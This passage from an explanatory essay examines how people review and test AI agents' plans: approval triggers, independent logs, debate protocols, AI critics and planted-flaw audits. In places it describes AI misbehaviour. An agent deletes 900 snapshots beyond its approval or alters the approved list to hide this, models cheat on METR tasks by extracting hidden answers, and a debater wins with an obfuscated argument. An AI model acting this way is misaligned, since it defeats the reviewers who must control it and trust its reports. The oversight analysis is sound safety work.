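| The other copy of a snapshot won't open | Keeps the snapshot and asks |
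| The storage service offers only permanent deletion | Stops and asks |
| Charges for moving the logs pass an agreed limit | Stops and asks |
| The agent can't complete a planned check | Stops and asks |

Each trigger is something that would undermine the reviewer's reasons for approving. A vaguer rule, such as "ask if anything important changes", would leave the agent to decide what is important. A rule to ask about every change would bring back approval fatigue. The Singapore document suggests relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That makes sense when the agent repeats the same kind of work, but a year of moving logs without trouble wouldn't show that it can be trusted to delete records that have no copy.

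### Comparing the plan with an independent log

After the run, the reviewer needs a record made by something other than the agent. The coding tool's log is one, but it may show the deletion of thousands of snapshots as a single command. The storage service's record is better because it lists each snapshot removed. The action a person sees when approving can also differ from the one that runs, so the reviewer should compare the approved plan with the recorded effects.

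A short program can compare the list of snapshots that the reviewer approved for deletion with the service's record of deleted snapshots in seconds. Any snapshot that appears only in the service's record was deleted without approval, and any that appears only on the approved list still has to be deleted. If the agent deletes the extra 900, the comparison will show 900 unapproved deletions, even though the divergence score is zero. The program must use a copy of the approved list that the agent can't change, because the agent's new listing would include the 900 and make everything appear to match.

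The comparison can prevent permanent harm only if the company can still undo the deletion. Chen and colleagues recommend that agents prefer drafts, dry runs, recycle bins and staged execution where the task allows. Zhu and Cai write that if an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control. In the storage example, the agent could move the first 100 snapshots to the trash and wait for the comparison before moving the rest. The company would empty the trash only after the final comparison showed no discrepancies and someone had confirmed that the protected records still opened.

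Having the agent stop for approval before every irreversible command might not take much of a reviewer's time. In the sessions Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 1,148 actions, or 0.3%, matched a list of such commands, which is about one for every five sessions. But the list covered coding commands, such as those that delete whole folders, so it would miss many other irreversible actions, including sending an email.

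The company can also prevent the unwanted deletions by giving the agent permission to delete only the snapshots on the approved list. The agent then can't delete the other 900, however it interprets the plan.

### What to do about the 900 snapshots

With these controls in place, the agent moves the 2,340 approved snapshots to the trash, leaves the 900 alone and asks about them. The plan meets its target without the 900, though the reviewer may be tempted to approve them at once because they fit a description the company has already accepted and, at the same average cost, would save about another $3,560 a month. If they resemble the original 2,400, about 75 have no other copy and about 22 hold protected records. The true figures could be much higher, because the second data centre may store different material.

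The agent's request should therefore sort the 900 the way the corrected plan sorted the first group, by whether each has another copy and whether the register protects it. The reviewer must also ask where the copies are. The company agreed to delete 2,200 of the original snapshots because each had a copy elsewhere, and some of those copies may be among the 900. If so, approving both deletions would destroy the data they hold.

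A colleague can look for such pairs by comparing the 900 with the list of copies that supported the first approval. If there are 40, the company can keep those copies or restore the originals while they are still in the trash. If nobody has time to look, the reviewer can refuse the new request and let the approved deletion stand, because the copies it relies on will still exist.

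## Reviewing plans for tasks too long or too technical to follow

The storage clean-up has two steps, and a reviewer can check both against records the company already keeps. Suppose the company asks its agent for two plans that are harder to check. One would move everything the company stores to a different cloud provider, in 300 steps over three months. The other would, in a single step, replace the encryption on the protected records with a scheme the agent designed itself. A reviewer could easily approve a bad version of either plan, because the first is too long to follow and the second is too technical.

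### Length and difficulty are separate problems

An engineer can follow any single step of the move, such as copying a folder, comparing file counts or switching a program to the new address. The whole plan is harder to review because it has so many steps and they can affect each other. Among 300 steps there are 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs, any of which might conflict. The plan also has to leave some decisions open. Step 40 might read "resolve any discrepancies in the customer database", and nobody can judge how the agent will do that before knowing what the discrepancies are.

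The encryption plan is short and fully specified, but an engineer who has never studied cryptography can't tell whether the scheme is sound, no matter how long they spend reviewing it.

More time, more reviewers or approval in stages would all help people review the move. They would do little for the encryption plan, because adding engineers who can't judge a cipher hardly improves the review. That plan needs a specialist reviewer, or a published standard in place of the cipher the agent invented. Many real plans are both long and technical, so a company should work out which problem it has before it adds reviewers.

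### How long agents' tasks have become

The usual measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long human experts need for each task, then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of those 228 tasks took eight hours or longer (METR, 2026).

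In November 2026, METR published new results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This figure is second-hand and rough.

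A horizon of a week means that the model fails half the time on tasks that would take a person a week, not that it can work unsupervised for a week. The estimates are also uncertain. METR (2026) warned in March that errors in the human times probably inflate the 50% horizons of the best models. One correction would lower them by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. METR's (2026) result for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model had cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

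Ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks, most of which software can score automatically. In OpenAI's own research, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour assignments and 35% of four-to-eight-hour assignments without human intervention in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Some work that looked finished contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. Naam concludes from company data like this, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in real jobs.

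Naam may be right about the level, but a reviewer still has a problem even if the true horizon is a day instead of a week. Someone who spends 15 minutes reviewing the plan for a two-hour task would need five hours to give a 40-hour task the same attention per hour of work. People will also be tempted to hand over tasks near the limit of what the agent can do, where it often fails and the plan is hardest to follow.

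### How missed flaws add up

A reviewer who catches most flaws may still be unlikely to catch every flaw in a long plan. If the reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each flaw, independently of the others, the chance of catching all *n* flaws is 0.9ⁿ, which is 35% for ten flaws and 4% for thirty.

But the reviewer doesn't have to catch every flaw at once. One is enough to send the plan back, and a plan with ten flaws would get past this reviewer untouched once in ten billion readings. What matters is whether any flaws remain when the reviewer finally approves. Suppose the agent repairs every flaw the reviewer finds without adding new ones, and the reviewer rereads the plan until a reading turns up nothing. Let *g*(*n*) be the chance that a plan starting with *n* flaws still has at least one at that point. Then *g*(1) = 0.1 and, for larger *n*,

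*g*(*n*) = 0.1ⁿ + Σ C(*n*, *j*) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ʲ × *g*(*j*).

The first term is the chance that the first reading finds nothing. The sum, from *j* = 1 to *n* − 1, covers the cases where a reading misses *j* flaws, which remain for the next reading. C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose those *j* flaws.

| Flaws at the start | One reading catches them all | Approved plan still has a flaw, if each reading is a fresh chance | Approved plan still has a flaw, if the reviewer never notices one flaw in ten |
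|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 4.6% | 65% |
| 30 | 4% | 3.9% | 96% |

If each reading has a fresh chance of catching each remaining flaw, a plan's length hardly affects the risk. The risk comes mainly from plans that get down to one flaw, which the next reading has a one-in-ten chance of missing. About 44% of plans that start with ten flaws reach that point, compared with 36% of those that start with thirty.

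The right-hand column differs only in assuming that the reviewer reliably catches nine flaws in ten but can't notice the tenth, perhaps because it involves the law and the reviewer is an engineer. Rereading then doesn't help, and the figures are the pessimistic ones again. Real reviewers are somewhere between these cases, but the sixty protected snapshots fit the right-hand column, so one reading by a colleague from the legal department would help more than twenty by an engineer.

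Two other assumptions could fail. The first is that repairs introduce no new flaws. If a reading finds 27 of 30 flaws and one repair in ten breaks something else, the repairs add an average of 2.7 flaws, nearly as many as the three the reviewer missed. The second is that flaws are unrelated. They often share a cause, which can help the reviewer. If the agent wrongly assumed that nobody needs data that no server uses, that mistake may spoil a dozen steps of the move. A reviewer who spots it in one step will know to look for it in the others.

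### Is checking a plan easier than making one?

People can keep reviewing plans from systems more capable than themselves only if checking work takes less ability than producing it, which is often the case. No known method lets today's computers find the two prime numbers that multiply to a given 600-digit number, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed answer instantly. An engineer who could not have designed a new pump can still run it and measure the flow. Paul Christiano, who proposed the approval-directed agents described earlier, argued in 2022 that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field of research and development.

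Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given program will stop. Plans contain many claims that are similarly easy to make true but hard to check. An agent could make the statement "nothing depends on these logs" true by creating logs that nobody uses. Checking the same statement about logs that have existed for years means ruling out every program, contract and person that might depend on them.

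Checking a plan may be too slow even when it is easier than writing one. "Easier" usually means that a person can check the plan with less work than they would need to write it. When an agent writes the plan, perhaps in ten minutes, an afternoon of checking can be the longest part of the job.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, took the most pessimistic view in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He argued that human checking can't make an AI system's plan safe to use if the plan is for a "pivotal act", an action decisive enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI system. If people can't already carry out such an act, he reasoned, the plan must rely on something the system has worked out and they haven't, so they can't use their own knowledge of the world to predict all its effects. If they could predict all the effects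 of a system's plans, he said, the system would be much weaker than they are in that field, and so of little use for the purpose.

Christiano replied in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, since it didn't match experience in research. He also rejected the idea that safety depends on a single decisive act, arguing that AI systems could make many contributions to safety research, which people could evaluate much as they evaluate each other's work. A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that safety researchers disagree deeply about which of their own contributions are sound, so checking may be hard in this field.

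Another weakness in Yudkowsky's argument is that it requires the reviewer to foresee all the effects of a plan, which nobody does for human plans either. A patient can sensibly consent to an operation without understanding the surgery if the hospital has a record of results. But such a record exists only when people have tried something before and could see when it failed, so this objection doesn't hold for a plan that will be carried out only once.

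The two sides are mostly right about different plans.

| Plan | Is checking easier than producing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the snapshots that a complete retention register allows | Yes | One comparison with the register settles the question |
| Schedule 300 steps so that no program is offline for more than an hour | Yes | Software can test each limit, though finding the schedule is hard |
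| Move the data in stages and keep the old copies | Mostly | Early stages test the later ones, and mistakes are reversible |
| Protect records with a newly invented cipher | No | Somebody has to rule out every attack, including those nobody has thought of |
| Take one irreversible action that depends on how millions of people respond | No | There is no trial run, and a far more capable planner may rely on facts the reviewer lacks |

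Only the last row resembles Yudkowsky's case, and few companies will ever review such a plan. The cipher example is a warning about more ordinary cases, because it doesn't require a superhuman planner. Amateurs regularly invent ciphers that they can't break themselves.

A reviewer can sometimes move a plan from the bottom of the table towards the top. For example, if the agent uses a published encryption standard that specialists have spent decades trying to break, the company only has to check that the agent has applied it properly.

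### Splitting the plan among reviewers

One way to review a plan that is long but not too technical is to divide it into parts small enough for one person to judge and give each part to a different reviewer. Each part lists the conditions it needs other parts to meet. In a move to a new provider, for example, one part might require the customer database to have been moved already. A final reviewer checks that the parts meet each other's conditions.

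The best-known demonstration of this idea, OpenAI's 2021 paper *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used books rather than plans. A model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had covered the whole book. People could judge each stage without reading the book. About 5% of the final summaries were as good as summaries written by people, but many read more like a list of events than a coherent account, because the model had no view of how the parts fitted together.

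Plans lose the same kind of information when they are split among reviewers. If the company splits the 300 steps into 30 parts of ten, each reviewer can compare the 45 pairs of steps in their own part. Together they cover 1,350 of the 44,850 pairs, or 3%. Most of the other pairs are of unrelated steps, but the final reviewer has to find the ones that aren't. For example, one reviewer could reasonably approve a step that closes the old accounts on day 60, while another reasonably approves a step that copies the tax archive from those accounts on day 75.

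Each step can therefore include a short list of what it reads, changes and relies on, so that software can flag any step that removes something a later one needs. The software would miss any dependency that nobody had listed, so it would catch the removal of the tax archive only if somebody had listed the archive.

A review can be split by subject as well as by step. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with coding agents and analysed 102 Reddit discussions. One developer in the study ran separate reviews for security and data loss, for gaps in the tests and for needless complexity, because a review that tries to cover everything "tends to produce generic advice". Splitting by subject could also help when a plan is too technical for one reviewer, because the company can give each subject to someone who knows it. A legal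 reviewer who reads all 300 steps for retention problems can see links between distant steps that a reviewer of ten steps would miss.

Splitting doesn't rescue the encryption plan, because an engineer who can't judge the cipher can't judge a tenth of it either.

### AI critics

Reviewers can also give the plan to an AI model and ask it to list the problems. They then judge each criticism, which is usually easier than finding the problem themselves. If the model writes "step 212 copies files from an account that step 180 closes", anyone can check those two steps.

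Experiments on other kinds of work are encouraging. In OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI tested a model it had trained to criticise code. Evaluators preferred the model's criticisms to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring mistakes.

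That critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer false bugs than the model did alone and caught a similar number of real ones, but this depended on their being able to tell the two apart. If the critic reports that the agent's cipher "leaks information through timing", an engineer who doesn't know cryptography has a second claim they can't check. They might reject a good scheme because of an imaginary fault, or dismiss a real fault because the critic's last three reports were false.

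A critic's report that a plan has no problems is less reliable than its report of a problem the reviewer can check, because the critic may be missing the same facts as the agent. Models also seem to be weaker judges when a question has no checkable answer. In METR's November evaluation, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An AI critic is therefore more useful for finding a conflict between two steps than for deciding whether the company should move at all.

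### Debate and arguments with hidden flaws

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models debate each other while a person judges, as a way for people to decide questions they couldn't work out alone.

To review a plan this way, one model might claim that the move will lose no data and support that claim with ten smaller ones. Its opponent picks the one that looks weakest, the first model divides that claim into ten more, and the process repeats. After four rounds, the full argument would rest on 10,000 basic claims, but the two models have narrowed their disagreement to one, such as whether a particular folder still has its 4,112 files after copying, and the judge checks only that claim. If the opponent always picks a false claim when there is one, a bad plan should lose.

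Khan and colleagues tested a simpler version in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The result supports debate more strongly for cases where the judge can't see the evidence or lacks the time to read it, as with a long plan, than for cases where the judge couldn't understand the evidence.

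The narrowing fails if the opponent can't find the false claim. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes an obfuscated argument as one that both debaters know is flawed, though neither has the computing power to locate the flaw. It considers such arguments the main way this type of debate could go wrong. In the encryption case, the model defending the cipher might offer 10,000 small claims, one of them false. Its opponent is sure that the cipher is weak but can't tell which claim is wrong, and a random pick has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. If the judge rules for the defender whenever the chosen claim is true, the defender of the weak cipher nearly always wins. The judge could instead believe any opponent who insists there is a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could then defeat every sound plan.

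In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one model, the prover, still divides its claim into parts, but its opponent, the estimator, now gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then disputes one of these estimates, and the debate continues on that part until it reaches something a person can check.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. It can assign each of the 10,000 claims a probability of 99.99%, and if the argument needs all of them and treats them as independent, the conclusion has a probability of 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that figure, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate is too low, which it can't do reliably if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

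The paper proves that an honest prover can always win if it can divide its claim into solvable parts in a stable way, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. It also proves that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable, using about as much computing power as its opponent.

The protocol rejects a sound plan if the only arguments for it are unstable. In the example, raising every estimate from 99.99% to 99.999% raises the probability of the conclusion from 37% to 90%, so the decision depends on differences that nobody could measure. Rejecting such arguments keeps the unsafe approval rate down but also lowers the legitimate approval rate. That is probably worthwhile for an irreversible plan, but a company that applied the protocol to every plan might find that its agent could do very little.

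These mathematical results assume idealised players. The safety case sketch is optimistic about the new protocol, but it acknowledges that real training reaches only an approximate balance between the debaters and says that any safety case would need a proof that the protocol approximates the ideal one. A reviewer can still use the idea of stability without running a debate. A plan that is safe because the old copies will stay in place for a year is easier to trust than one that is safe only if 10,000 separate things go right.

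### Setting several agents against one plan

Developers already use a rough version of criticism and debate. In the Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues analysed, one developer had Claude write a plan and Codex criticise it, and reported that "they loop till agreement". Another asked two models for separate plans, had each revise its plan using the other's good ideas, and then had the better model merge them. Others used models from several companies because each model had its own blind spots. Some developers had an agent question them about the task before it wrote anything, which can reveal unstated requirements that a second model couldn't guess.

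Park and colleagues described what people do but didn't measure whether it works. They also selected the discussions with the most material on supervision, so their sample was mainly enthusiasts.

The benefit depends on whether the models miss different flaws. If each of two models misses 20% of the flaws and their misses are independent, 4% get past both. If the second model also misses half of the flaws that the first one misses, 10% get past both. Using models from different companies may reduce the overlap, but neither model has access to what the user didn't write down. One of the 19 developers said that a plan "cannot capture all of my intent" and that the agent fills some gaps by guessing. This developer saw the wrong guesses only in the finished work.

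When two models review a plan in a loop until neither finds a problem, the flaws that remain are the ones both models miss. The person then receives a plan without the small mistakes that might have made them suspicious. They would learn more from a list of the models' disagreements, including any objections that one model withdrew and the reason it gave.

### Praise also works on models

An AI reviewer's judgement can shift with the wording, as the earlier test of the model Jev showed, even though it doesn't get tired or rush to finish. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested whether sales language affects which tool a model picks. In each trial, a model was given a request and descriptions of two tools, and had to choose one. Some descriptions included praise that couldn't be checked, such as "a world-class weather forecast tool".

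Combining four kinds of praise in a tool's description made two small OpenAI models more likely to pick that tool, by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. A checkable specification had about the same effect as a single superlative. The order of the descriptions mattered even more. When the two descriptions were identical, the first tool was picked about 72 percentage points more often than the second.

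Praise led these models to choose tools whose numerical limit was too small for the job, but never tools that lacked the right region or language. GPT-5.4-nano picked a tool with too small a limit in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. These mistakes were most common when the model had to convert units or notice a small shortfall, for instance when it had to choose between limits of 5 megabytes and 2 gigabytes for a 300-megabyte file.

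In a less controlled study of five models, all favoured the sales-heavy description, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so least. A warning that some tools were commercial partners changed only Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices. Listing the limits in separate fields and removing the sales text worked better, raising GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices on numerical limits from 49% to 88%. Most of that improvement came from removing the sales text, since the model chose correctly 84% of the time when it read ordinary prose without it.

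Wang's main results cover two small models and are provisional until independent raters have finished checking the phrases. Wang separated numerical limits from other limits only after seeing the data. Choosing a tool also differs from reviewing a plan, because the models had to pick one of the two tools and couldn't reject both. Larger models with time to reason might do better.

The storage plan contains the kind of comparison that caused trouble. It deletes snapshots more than 180 days old, but the company has to keep some records for seven years. A sentence calling the step "a safe, industry-standard clean-up" might distract a reviewing model from the mismatch. Before asking a model to review the plan, the company can remove that sentence and state both limits in days, as "delete after 180 days" and "keep for 2,555 days". If it wants the model to choose between plans, it can ask twice,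 with the order reversed the second time, and disregard any preference that changes.

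## Testing whether an approval procedure works

Suppose the storage company now has its agents submit plans for all kinds of work, and its reviewers approve 980 of 1,000 in a year. That approval rate could mean that the agents plan well or that nobody reads the plans, because it doesn't show whether the 20 rejected plans were the bad ones.

The company can learn how reviewers treat bad plans by sending them some that it knows are bad. Looking at past approvals again won't show this, because the company doesn't know which of the approved plans were bad.

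### Planting flaws among real plans

A planted flaw is a known defect that a tester puts into a plan to see whether reviewers catch it. The tester takes a real plan that specialists have checked and changes one thing to make it unacceptable. In the storage plan, the tester might put a protected snapshot back on the deletion list, or change the age limit from 180 days to 18. The plan then joins the reviewer's normal queue. Clicking "approve" must only record the decision, and software outside the agent's control has to prevent the plan from running, because a missed flaw could otherwise cause real damage.

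The tester should record what reviewers decide as well as what they notice. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* describes a trial in which five radiotherapy staff checked scans with planted errors. One of them pointed out every error aloud but was distracted and approved all the scans.

Testing with planted flaws measures only the unsafe approval rate. To measure the legitimate approval rate, the tester also needs plans known to be sound. Unaltered plans can have flaws of their own, so specialists have to check a random sample of them, preferably before learning what the reviewers decided.

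The tester should break down both rates by type of flaw, length of plan and when in the day the reviewer saw the plan. If the unsafe approval rate climbs through the afternoon, approval fatigue is a likely cause. This comparison is fair only if the tester assigns plans to times at random, since the longest plans might otherwise all come in the afternoon.

Hospitals have run tests like this. Cancer doctors often meet to review each other's radiotherapy plans. For *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) randomly inserted plans with simulated errors into these meetings. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* reports that the doctors missed 45% of the errors, and that the time spent on a plan and its place in the session may have affected detection.

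### What an average can hide

In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested the review of treatment plans written by software. Their prototype designs prostate cancer treatment after a person enters the dose and the margin, a band around the target that the beam also treats. They produced plans from the scans of 20 past patients and deliberately entered a wrong dose, a wrong margin or both for five of them. Five medical physicists from one hospital then reviewed all 20 plans.

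The physicists caught about 80% of the wrong doses and never objected to a correct one. They did much worse on margins. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Physicist | Wrong margins caught, out of 4 | Correct margins accepted, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 2 |
| D and E (each) | 0 | 16 |

The five physicists had a combined unsafe approval rate of 40% for margins and a legitimate approval rate of 61%, but these averages don't describe any one of them. Two never commented on margins, while the other three checked them but often couldn't tell correct margins from incorrect ones. A reminder might help the first two, since one physicist who had ignored margins began to flag them after the subject came up. The other three need a better way to measure margins.

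The faulty plans also met their dose targets for the margin somebody had entered, and fell short only when the researchers applied the correct one. Labelling the affected structures "NonStandardMargin" made no difference. With five reviewers and five faulty plans, the study is too small to give precise rates, but it shows why a company should not combine different flaws into one score.

### The same plan in two descriptions

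To measure whether wording sways reviewers, the tester writes two truthful descriptions of the same plan. The tester pairs reviewers with similar jobs and experience, randomly chooses which person in each pair gets which description, and subtracts one description's approval rate from the other's. A planted-flaw test doesn't measure this effect.

The tester writes both descriptions from a single list of facts about what the commands would do. For the original snapshot step, the pair might be:

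- "Delete 2,400 snapshots. The retention rules do not protect 2,340 of them."
- "Delete 2,400 snapshots. The retention rules protect 60 of them."

The two descriptions contain the same facts, because a reader can work out either one from the other by subtraction. They should also have the same layout and order, and be about the same length. Before the test, two colleagues who don't know its purpose can each read a different version and write down what the plan would do. If their accounts differ, the tester should rewrite the pair.

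When two versions of a plan present the same facts differently, each reviewer should see only one. A reviewer who has approved the first may recognise the second and repeat the decision to be consistent, or may notice the difference and guess what the test is about.

Small effects take many decisions to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a drop in approval from 85% to 75%, at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 250 decisions for each wording. Few companies have 500 reviewers, but each reviewer can judge several plans. Half the reviewers get plan 1 in the reassuring wording and plan 2 in the alarming one, and the other half get the reverse. Each reviewer then sees both wordings without reading the same plan twice, though the analysis has to account for the similarity between one person's decisions.

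### Catching fifty-nine in a row

A perfect score on ten planted flaws is only weak evidence that reviewers rarely miss such flaws. If reviewers miss 5% of flaws of a certain kind, and each decision is independent, their chance of catching *n* in a row is 0.95ⁿ. This is 60% for ten flaws, 5.1% for 58 and 4.8% for 59. So if they catch 59 in a row, the company can claim with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of such flaws. Here, 95% confidence means that reviewers who miss 5% or more would pass the test less than one time in twenty.

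A single miss doesn't have to end the test if the tester has allowed for it in advance.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Flaws needed if reviewers miss none | Flaws needed if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| They miss fewer than 10% | 29 | 46 |
| They miss fewer than 5% | 59 | 93 |
| They miss fewer than 1% | 299 | 473 |

The tester has to choose the column before starting. A tester who extends the test after each miss until the results are good enough to pass will eventually pass some reviewers who should have failed.

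Good reviewers often fail this test. A team that misses just 2% of flaws has only a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row, so a failure doesn't show that the team misses more than 5%. A pass applies only to the kind of flaw the tester planted, so testing five kinds separately takes 295 flawed plans.

### When one plan in a hundred is unsafe

Most rejections can be mistaken even when reviewers approve most legitimate plans and reject most unsafe ones. In the approval-screen experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people using the best of the four screens approved 24.2% of unsafe requests and 85.8% of legitimate ones. If the company's reviewers had the same rates on 1,000 plans, 10 of them unsafe, they would reject about 8 unsafe plans and 141 legitimate ones.

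| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans | 2.4 | 7.6 | 10 |
| Good plans | 849 | 141 | 990 |
| All plans | 852 | 148 | 1,000 |

Only 7.6 of the 148 rejections are right, or about 5%. In the experiment, 91 of 108 rejections were right, or 84%. The rejection rates for safe and unsafe requests are the same in both cases, but half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, compared with 1% of the company's plans.

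The review still helps, because without it all ten unsafe plans would go ahead instead of two or three. But the company rejects about 18 good plans for each unsafe one it stops, and reviewers who keep hearing that their objections were mistaken may stop objecting. A colleague could recheck the 148 rejected plans, which would get many good ones approved but might let some unsafe ones through.

### Why people miss rare flaws

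The calculation assumes that reviewers would keep the same rates when unsafe plans became rare, which is doubtful. People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the best-known result, from Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

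Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (an average shift of 1.80 standard deviations). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change (0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.37). Radiologists and airport security officers were not reliably less affected than novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average shift.

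If plan reviewers respond in the same way, they will approve a larger share of both good and bad plans. Suppose they can still distinguish good plans from bad ones as well as before, but their willingness to reject falls by the amount that would raise a miss rate from 7% to 30%. In the standard model of such decisions, which uses two bell curves of equal width, that is a shift of 0.95 standard deviations.

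| | Rates from the experiment | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | 24% | 60% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 86% | 98% |
| Unsafe plans approved, out of 10 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Good plans rejected, out of 990 | 141 | 21 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 5% | 16% |

The reviewers would annoy their colleagues far less but let through more than twice as many unsafe plans. Reading a plan differs from searching an image, so these figures are not a forecast, but they show how misleading a test can be if half its plans are flawed. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary the share of unsafe requests.

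A tester can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by mixing the planted flawed plans with many ordinary ones. Adding 59 flawed plans to the company's 1,000 raises the share of flawed plans from 1% to 6.5%, so the reviewers' task is somewhat easier during the test than afterwards.

### How airports use false threats

Airports have long run a version of this test. Threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of passengers' bags. After screeners respond, they learn that the image was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports under EU rules, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass an exam before returning to work. At the European airport in the study, screeners caught an average of 88% of the test images.

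They might not catch 88% of real weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The two figures come from different settings, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much easier false threats are to find. Still, a company would be unwise to assume that people catch real examples at the same rate as inserted ones.

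Planting false threats may itself make people better at finding rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, 80% of the planted targets were one letter and 20% were another. On the ordinary trials, detection of the frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. In another experiment, planting one letter did not improve detection of a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking suggested that the benefit favored the frequently planted letter because people looked first at shapes that resembled it.

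If plan reviewers behave similarly, those at a company that plants only wrong age limits will get better at catching wrong age limits, and the company's test scores would overstate how well they catch other flaws. Having a second person review each plan is another way to improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people examine each scan.

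Becker and colleagues recommend telling people immediately when they have missed a planted target, but feedback on every decision may do harm. Caruso and colleagues found a larger drop in willingness to report targets in studies that gave feedback after each trial, perhaps because nearly all of the feedback confirmed that there was no target. A sensible compromise is to tell reviewers promptly about planted flaws without telling them that each routine approval was correct.

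### Recognisable tests and unimagined flaws

A test overstates performance if reviewers can tell that it is a test. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with false threats. The screeners judged that 24% had visible artefacts, such as an object that seemed to pass through a shoe, and 26% showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these problems. That share was 65% for threats placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats placed in a bag.

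News of a test can also spread among reviewers. In the study of doctors' meetings, detection rose from 33% in the first five weeks to 73% in the last four, while more of the doctors learned about the test. The later figure may reflect their suspicion more than their ordinary reviewing.

Reviewers can recognize a test plan by a phrase the agent never uses or a snapshot that appears in no other record, which is a reason to alter real plans instead of inventing new ones. Afterwards, the tester can ask reviewers which plans they thought were tests. If they identify the tests better than chance, the measured unsafe approval rate is probably lower than the true rate.

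Testers can plant only flaws they can imagine, which is a harder problem. Nobody would have planted a protected snapshot before someone at the company had thought of the retention register. The reviewers could have caught 59 wrong age limits in a row and still approved the loss of the sixty records. The company can widen the range of flaws by asking a lawyer, a security specialist and an engineer each to plant one that their colleagues would miss. It can also reuse flaws that caused past accidents, such as the old state file that led to the deletion of Grigorev's database.

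Testers can also use real failures to check the test. When reviewers approve a bad plan and someone discovers the flaw later, the tester can compare it with the planted flaws. If most of the real flaws are of kinds nobody planted, the test is a poor measure of the company's actual risk.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. An agent that tidies cloud storage would probably fall outside that group. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

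- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor its operation;
- remain aware that they may rely too much on its output;
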